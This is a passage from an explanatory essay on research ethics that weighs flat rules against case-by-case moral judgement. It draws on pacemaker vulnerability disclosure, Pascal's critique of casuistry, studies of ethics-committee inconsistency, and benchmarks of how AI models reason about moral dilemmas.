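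In another version, the company would repair the flaw but also sue, which would prevent the researchers from publishing for three years. Telling the company first still protects users, but now it harms the researchers. The harm is modest for tenured professors but much larger for a doctoral student who needs the paper to graduate and start a job, and a professor should hesitate to impose it on her.

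A dispute over real heart devices depended on similar details. In August 2016 the security firm MedSec told the investment firm Muddy Waters about flaws it claimed to have found in St. Jude Medical's devices, and Muddy Waters published the claims after betting that St. Jude's shares would fall. MedSec said that St. Jude had a history of neglecting security, which would put the case in the second row. Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA objected that publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it "may put patients at a greater risk", as CenterWatch's *St. Jude cybersecurity vulnerabilities spark medical device hacking debate* reports. The bet is a reason to doubt that the two firms weighed the options impartially, though it doesn't show that St. Jude would have acted on a private warning.

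Abbott, which had since bought St. Jude, released a software update for its pacemakers in August 2017. About 465,000 Americans had one of the affected devices, and nobody had reported any harm from the flaws, according to the American Hospital Association (2017). The update took about three minutes in a clinic, but it carried a risk. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reports that in an earlier update, 0.161% of devices had gone back to their old software and 0.003% had stopped working completely. At those rates, updating all 465,000 would have left about 750 with the old software and about 14 not working at all.

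The FDA advised doctors to discuss both risks with each patient at the next regular visit and not to replace the devices as a precaution. That seems right. A patient whose heart depends on the pacemaker for every beat has more to lose from a failed update than one who needs it only occasionally. Unlike the patients in Scenario A, both have a useful decision to make, and they can't make it if nobody tells them about the flaw.

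### Stating the verdict with its conditions

A bare "yes" or "no" to telling patients would hide everything that the changes revealed. A better verdict on Scenario A would read:

- **Silence is acceptable if** nobody can exploit the flaw, patients could do nothing useful with the news, many would harm themselves on hearing it, and the researchers would answer truthfully if a patient asked.
- **Silence is not acceptable if** attacks are possible and patients could protect themselves, or if it mainly protects the researchers or the manufacturer.
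- **A delay is acceptable if** someone is working on a repair and early publication would help attackers.

The conditions also show when to reconsider a verdict. Kohno and his colleagues observe that what seems right in computer security can change as researchers learn more about what attackers can do. Researchers who stayed silent because they thought an attack was impossible should reconsider if someone demonstrates one. In practice, researchers should be slow to rely on the first condition, because nobody can know that the chance of an attack is exactly zero.

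### Scoring the reasoning instead of the answer

Careful people can still reach opposite verdicts on Scenario A, so a verdict alone is poor evidence of how well someone reasoned. Some researchers now score the reasoning separately. *MOREBENCH* (2025) is a test of this kind for AI language models. Its creators recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a very harmful mistake, to +3, for something essential, and belongs to one of five categories. The examples below apply them to Scenario A:

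- **Identifying:** Notice the relevant considerations and state any assumptions. A good answer would mention new patients as well as those who already have the device.
- **Clear process:** Set out the reasoning systematically and support it.
- **Logical process:** Explain how the considerations bear on each other and lead to the conclusion. An answer might explain why a risk of zero weakens the duty to tell.
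- **Helpful outcome:** Make clear what the options are and what would follow from each.
- **Harmless outcome:** Don't recommend anything illegal or harmful, such as publishing instructions for an attack.

To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, the creators had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two groups of arguments received nearly equal average scores, 0.53 and 0.55. The creators then tested 14 models from 2025, which on average satisfied 81% of the criteria for harmlessness but only 48% of those for logical process. The models were better at avoiding bad advice than at explaining how one consideration outweighs another, which is the hardest part for people too.

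A checklist has its own biases. Longer reasoning has more chances to satisfy a criterion, and some smaller models beat larger ones from the same company, probably because they wrote more. In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue to the summit for medical research when a climber named Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness. An answer loses three points for claiming that either choice is always correct, so someone who sincerely holds an absolute principle starts at a disadvantage. The 20 criteria mention the research grant, the team's reputation and the views of Alex's friend Maya, but none gives credit for asking what Alex wants, or whether Alex is too confused to say.

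## When is a flat rule better than judging each case?

Someone who badly wants a particular answer can follow all seven steps for judging a new case and still arrive at it. A flat rule makes this harder, because people apply it without asking whether the case is an exception. When the case is an exception, the rule gives the wrong answer. A flat rule is better if its wrong answers do less harm than the mistakes people would make by judging each case themselves.

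### Pascal's complaint

Blaise Pascal thought that casuists could find an excuse for anything. In his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), a Jesuit proudly explains to a visitor how casuists resolve hard cases. The priest says that a man may do something that most theologians forbid if one respected author permits it, because one such author makes an opinion "probable" and anyone may act on a probable opinion. A gentleman may fight a man who insulted him if he directs his intention to defending his honour rather than to revenge. A witness may swear that he didn't do something, although he did, if he silently adds "before I was born".

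Pascal picked the most lenient authors he could find, and the Jesuits accused him of quoting them unfairly. But the problem was real enough that Pope Innocent XI condemned 65 lax opinions in 1679, including some about silent additions. Each trick distorts something sensible. Experts do disagree, for example, and a doctor may reasonably side with a minority of them. But the man who wants the exception also chooses the author and describes his own intention. Jonsen and Toulmin replied, fairly, that Pascal had exposed an abuse of casuistry and not a fault in the method, but a method that is easy to abuse is still a poor choice for people with a strong motive to abuse it.

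### What a rule does

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer discussed a restaurant with a sign that reads "No dogs allowed". The owner doesn't want diners to be annoyed, and dogs often annoy them. But the sign keeps out an old labrador that would sleep under the table, and lets in a shrieking parrot. A doorman treats the sign as a rule only if he turns the labrador away even though he can see it would bother nobody. If he asks each time whether the dog would be a nuisance, he is judging each case and using the sign as a reminder.

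So a rule that never gave a wrong answer would have almost no effect. A no-dogs rule gives some wrong answers, but it lets the owner decide quickly and lets customers know before they leave home whether to bring the dog. Schauer also stressed that rules take power away from the person who would otherwise decide. Without a rule, a doorman who dislikes certain customers can judge all their dogs annoying, so the less the owner trusts him, the stronger the case for a rule.

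*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, compares two kinds of law. "Do not exceed 30 miles per hour" is a rule, because lawmakers decide beforehand what drivers may do. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what speed was reasonable. A good rule takes more work to write, since someone has to study the roads first. A standard takes more work each time a driver tries to predict what it requires or a judge applies it. Rules are therefore better for similar situations that recur often, and standards for rare and varied ones.

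American regulations require researchers to report unexpected problems "promptly", a standard that probably should have been a flat rule. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* notes that this may mean 24 hours at one institution, five business days at another and ten calendar days at a third. Each institution has had to set its own deadline when regulators could have set one for all of them, and a researcher who works with all three has to learn three deadlines.

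Kaplow added that rules need not be simple. A rule can contain twenty exceptions, as long as somebody wrote them down in advance.

### Two levels of moral thinking

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare argued for moral rules by imagining two extremes. An archangel with unlimited knowledge, perfect reasoning and no selfish motives could work out the best act in every situation. A "prole" with extreme human weaknesses would have to rely on sound principles learned from others. Real people resemble both to some extent, so Hare thought they should use critical thinking, as the archangel does, to choose their principles in quiet moments, and then follow them almost automatically under pressure.

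Suppose a researcher working at midnight before a deadline thinks that leaving out one awkward result would make her paper clearer and probably mislead nobody. She may be right, but most people who think this in her situation are wrong, and she can't easily tell whether she is an exception. Hare would advise her to follow the rule against omitting such results and not reopen the question.

J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, wrote in 1956 that it is "rule worship" to follow a rule when we know that breaking it would do more good. His objection is convincing when we do know, but a mistaken person, like a driver who wrongly thinks the road is empty, usually feels just as certain. Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could justify a rule by its usefulness and still follow it without weighing each case, since a person who regards honesty as a useful habit will be tempted to drop it whenever it stops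 being useful. But some people do manage it. A recovering alcoholic can explain exactly why he never drinks and still refuse to consider whether one glass at his daughter's wedding would hurt. If he reconsidered at every party, he would eventually decide to drink.

### Prohibitions that other people rely on

Some rules are useful mainly because people know in advance that nobody will consider an exception. In 1978 a young man in England confessed to killing a girl, then changed his story and blamed his stepfather. A jury acquitted him. When prosecutors later charged the stepfather with murder, the defence wanted to see the notes of what the young man had first told his lawyers. The House of Lords refused in 1995, although the notes might have helped the stepfather. The judges thought that clients would hold back part of the truth from their lawyers if they knew a court might later make an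 exception for them.

An exception can also harm people who had no part in it. In 2011 the CIA ran a fake hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, Pakistan, hoping to get DNA from children in Osama bin Laden's house. The plan may have looked justified on its own, since bin Laden had organised the murder of thousands of people, but the Taliban used the story against genuine vaccinators. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that vaccination rates fell most in districts where Islamist parties had strong support. In 2014 the White House said that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover. Parents can't check which vaccinators are genuine, so a promise to deceive them only for very good reasons would be useless to them.

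Under the United Nations Convention against Torture (1984), "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war, can justify torture. One can support this rule without deciding whether torture would be wrong in every imaginable case. If officials were allowed to torture in emergencies, they would have to judge whether they were in one, and frightened officials tend to see emergencies where there are none. To be ready for a case where torture really was justified, a government would also have to train torturers in advance, and it could then use them in other cases.

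### How reliable is case-by-case judgement?

Arguments for flat rules depend on people judging individual cases badly, which researchers have tested. Ethics committees are a good test because their members deliberate in groups and usually have nothing to gain from the answer. At one symposium on medical ethics, mock committees reviewed eight protocols that real committees had already approved. They judged that only three gave enough information for review and only one offered sufficient ethical guarantees. They thought five needed further safeguards, particularly over informed consent, and considered the problems in two unresolvable. The exercise can't show which reviewers were right, and mock committees can be strict without delaying anyone's research.

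Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, ran a more realistic test by sending an identical protocol to 12 British committees. The committees had agreed to take part but did not know which application was the test. The proposed trial compared stopping premature babies' milk feeds during a blood transfusion with continuing them. Both practices were already common, and doctors followed them without asking parents for consent. In the trial, staff would explain the study to parents and include their babies unless the parents opted out.

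Nine committees approved the trial, and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid. If the question has one right answer, at least a quarter of the committees got it wrong. Trace and Kolstoe (2017) report in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* that two of the three thought opt-out consent was inappropriate for any randomised trial, so part of the disagreement was about whether to apply a flat rule.

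Trace and Kolstoe also analysed two exercises in which English committees reviewed real applications. Fifteen committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurring urinary infections. Nine gave provisional opinions, which ask for changes before approval, and six gave unfavourable ones. Two of these committees picked at random would have disagreed about half the time. Of the 20 committees that reviewed a "safer sleep box" for babies who share their parents' bed, 15 gave provisional opinions and five gave unfavourable ones.

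The committees' reasons varied even more. They raised 130 different points about the herbal trial, but only eight of those points came up in more than half of the committees. Some of the committees that rejected the studies might have approved them if they could have questioned the researchers, as they normally would.

Ethics reviewers elsewhere also disagree. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports that 44 of 60 committees in an international study were willing to waive consent and 16 were not. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* reports that some hospitals in Italy and Israel could join a sepsis study while others in the same country could not, despite national guidance. *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* reports that American experts disagree even about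 whether research using only existing records poses "minimal risk", one of the conditions for waiving consent.

Training in ethics doesn't obviously help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas changed their verdicts about as much as it changed other people's. They repeated the test in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. Everyone read two cases about a runaway boxcar that would kill five people. In one, somebody flips a switch to divert it towards a single person. In the other, somebody stops it by pushing or dropping a person into its path.

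Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Flipping the switch averaged 3.2 when read first and 4.2 when read second. Of the philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts as equally good or bad when the switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. The comparison included only 99 of these specialists, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but nothing suggests that the order affected them less than it affected anyone else.

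Wording mattered too. Participants chose between a programme that would save some people for certain and one that might save everybody or nobody. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the text said how many people would "be saved", and 79% did when it said how many would "die". Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which could explain the effect of wording but not why answers also depended on the order of the questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering, which reduced neither effect. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects.

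The finding matters for the method of comparing cases by changing one detail at a time, because the case we start from may affect the conclusion we reach. Going through the cases again in reverse order takes little effort and would show when this has happened.

Judgement is worse when the judge has something to gain. In an experiment in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), each "dictator" chose between two payments for himself and a stranger. Option A gave him $6 and the stranger $1, and option B gave each of them $5. In this version, 74% chose B (Spiekermann, 2013, *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*). In a second version, the dictator's payments stayed the same, but the stranger's were equally likely to be the same or swapped, so that A gave the stranger $5 and B gave $1. The dictator could click a button to find out which, for free. Of the dictators, 44% didn't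 click, and 86% of those took the $6.

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment under the same title, confirmed the result with a double-blind design. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), an analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. Such people can avoid finding out whom their actions affect without lying to themselves.

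People can also adjust a principle to suit their interests. Spiekermann describes an experiment by the economist James Konow in which pairs of people stuffed the same number of envelopes but were credited with different amounts for arbitrary reasons. The better-paid person in each pair then divided their joint earnings, and kept 59% on average. Konow next asked these people to divide money between two strangers in the same positions, with nothing to gain themselves. On average they still favoured the better-paid stranger, while people who had divided money only between strangers split it equally. Some of the first group had apparently persuaded themselves that the arbitrary pay was deserved.

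Someone who seeks outside advice still has to describe the case. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (March 2026) tested how much the description affects AI advisers' judgments. They took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. An AI model rewrote the posts in several ways, and four others, released in 2024 and 2025, judged every version.

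Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than changed when the models judged an unchanged post again. Retelling the same conflict in a neutral first-person or third-person voice changed 24.3%. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea even though caffeine made her anxious. After his closing question was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him.

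Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a third-person version can lose hints about the narrator's intentions. Newer models may also be steadier. Still, a person who dislikes one verdict can retell the story in another voice, much as Pascal's sinner could look for another theologian. Verdicts changed least in one-sided cases. When a model had blamed only the other person, rewriting the story changed its verdict 8.9% of the time, compared with 54% when it had blamed nobody.

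### Comparing the two kinds of mistake

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when a rule does better. Suppose a kind of act is usually wrong, and we can either forbid it outright or let someone judge each case.

- *f* is the share of cases that are true exceptions, in which the act is right.
- *m* is the chance that the judge misses a true exception and refuses.
- *e* is the chance that the judge permits an act that is not an exception.
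- *A* is the cost of a wrong refusal, and *B* the cost of a wrong permission.

A flat rule wrongly refuses every true exception, so its average cost per case is *fA*. Judgement makes both kinds of mistake:

cost of judgement = *fmA* + (1 − *f*)*eB*

First, suppose exceptions are rare and wrong permissions are very harmful, with *f* = 0.02, *m* = 0.3, *e* = 0.05, *A* = 10 and *B* = 50. The average harm per case is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 under the rule. Under judgement it is 0.02 × 0.3 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.06 + 2.45 = 2.51, more than twelve times as much. The judge gets 95% of the ordinary cases right, but there are so many of them that the harm from the other 5% outweighs what she gains on the exceptions. To do better than the rule, she would have to permit fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 ordinary cases.

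If exceptions are common and both mistakes are equally bad, with *f* = 0.3, *m* = 0.3, *e* = 0.01 and *A* = *B* = 10, the expected loss is 3.0 under the rule and 0.9 + 0.07 = 0.97 under judgement. The judge would still do better than the rule even if she wrongly permitted 29% of the ordinary cases.

Nobody knows these numbers for most real decisions, and *A* and *B* are themselves moral judgements. The committee experiments show that some reviewers must be wrong, but not whether they refuse too much or permit too much. The model also treats cases as separate. If people hear that exceptions are possible, they will learn to describe their cases as exceptions, which raises *e*. A single exposed exception can also destroy trust, as in Pakistan, which raises *B*. Both effects favour a flat rule, but a rule may also harm the same people again and again. A ban on dogs might do little harm on average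 and still keep every blind customer with a guide dog out of every restaurant in town.

### The harm that rigid rules do

Critics of uniform ethics review think that committees underrate how much is lost when they wrongly refuse a study. Stevenson, Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *Reconsidering 'ethics' and 'quality' in healthcare research*, object to applying the model of a medical trial to all health research. An ethnographer may spend months on a hospital ward watching how people work. She can't get signed consent from everyone who walks through, and asking each of them would change the behaviour she came to observe. She also can't list every risk beforehand, because her questions develop as she learns. The paper quotes the sociologist Robert Dingwall, who says that social researchers do nothing comparable to "injecting someone with potentially toxic green stuff".

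In *Can a one-size-fits-all research ethics review process work across all disciplines?* (Kolstoe and Carpenter, 2023), David Carpenter argues that insisting on individual consent can be wrong in research on a community, whose members may prefer to decide at a meeting. Simon Kolstoe replies that choosing a suitable form of consent is an ethics committee's job, and that researchers whose plans change can return for approval. Despite their disagreement, both want independent review of every study, which is a flat rule, and neither wants the same form of consent for all studies.

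Rigid consent rules may also have cost lives. ISIS-2, a large trial in the 1980s, tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks and found that both saved lives. *Ethics review roulette* cites an estimate that slow recruitment in the United States led to about 10,000 unnecessary deaths, based on a comparison of American and British consent requirements. The estimate covers everything that slowed recruitment, so the consent rules may not account for all the deaths. Still, it suggests that *A* can be large, even though nobody can identify the patients who died while waiting for a result.

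Rules don't remove judgement either. In the herbal medicine exercise, English committees interpreted the word "storage" differently under the same law on human tissue. BERA's *When walking on marshland, occasionally expect to lose your wellies*, a blog post on educational research, says more generally that even following a rule in ethics requires judgement. A rule limits what people have to judge, and that helps only if its wording is easier to apply than the question it replaces. "Ask before you record anyone" is easier to apply than "respect people's privacy", while "do no unreasonable harm" still leaves people to decide which harms are unreasonable.

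### Rules with a way out

Most institutions use something between a flat rule and open judgement. A presumption forbids the act unless there is a strong case for an exception, so doubtful cases follow the rule. Compared with open judgement, this lowers *e* and raises *m*. It works poorly if the person who wants the exception also decides whether the case is strong enough, because he will read the evidence in his own favor, as Konow's participants did with the pay scale.

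A rule with a list of exceptions keeps more of a flat rule's benefits than judging each case does. A restaurant can refuse dogs except guide dogs, and English doctors must keep patients' secrets but also report certain infectious diseases to the authorities. A patient can still rely on such a rule, since she can find out beforehand what her doctor will disclose. But nobody foresees every exception, so somebody has to revise the list from time to time, preferably when no case is waiting for a decision.

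A third design lets people grant an unforeseen exception only if a second reviewer with no stake in the exception agrees. The table extends the invented model. It assumes that two reviewers make mistakes independently and that a written list covers three quarters of the true exceptions without mistakes.

| Design | Rare exceptions, very harmful permissions | Common exceptions, equal harms |
|---|---|---|
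| Flat rule | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| One person judges | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| Two reviewers must both agree | 0.22 | 1.53 |
| Rule with listed exceptions | 0.05 | 0.75 |

In the first situation, adding a second reviewer prevents nearly all the damage that a single judge does, though the flat rule still does slightly better. In the second, requiring two signatures blocks so many good exceptions that a single judge does better. The list does best in both situations because the model assumes that people apply it perfectly, which they won't.

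Keeping the second reviewer independent is also hard. If she reads the first reviewer's notes, or hears the story only from the applicant, both reviewers are likely to make the same mistake. The experiments on order and narration suggest giving her a version written by someone who would lose from the exception, and asking for her verdict before she hears the first reviewer's. An institution can also save her time by sending her only the difficult cases. English research committees, for example, have a quicker "proportionate review" for less contentious studies.

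Emergencies leave no time for a second opinion, so some hospital computer systems have "break-glass" access. A nurse who needs an unconscious patient's restricted record can open it at once, but she must enter a reason, which a privacy officer may read the next day. A nurse who is merely curious about a famous patient can open his record just as quickly, though she would have to explain herself afterwards. Reviewing access afterwards works because most wrong decisions about records do limited damage. When the harm is irreversible, as with a lethal injection, a second person has to review the decision before anyone acts on it.
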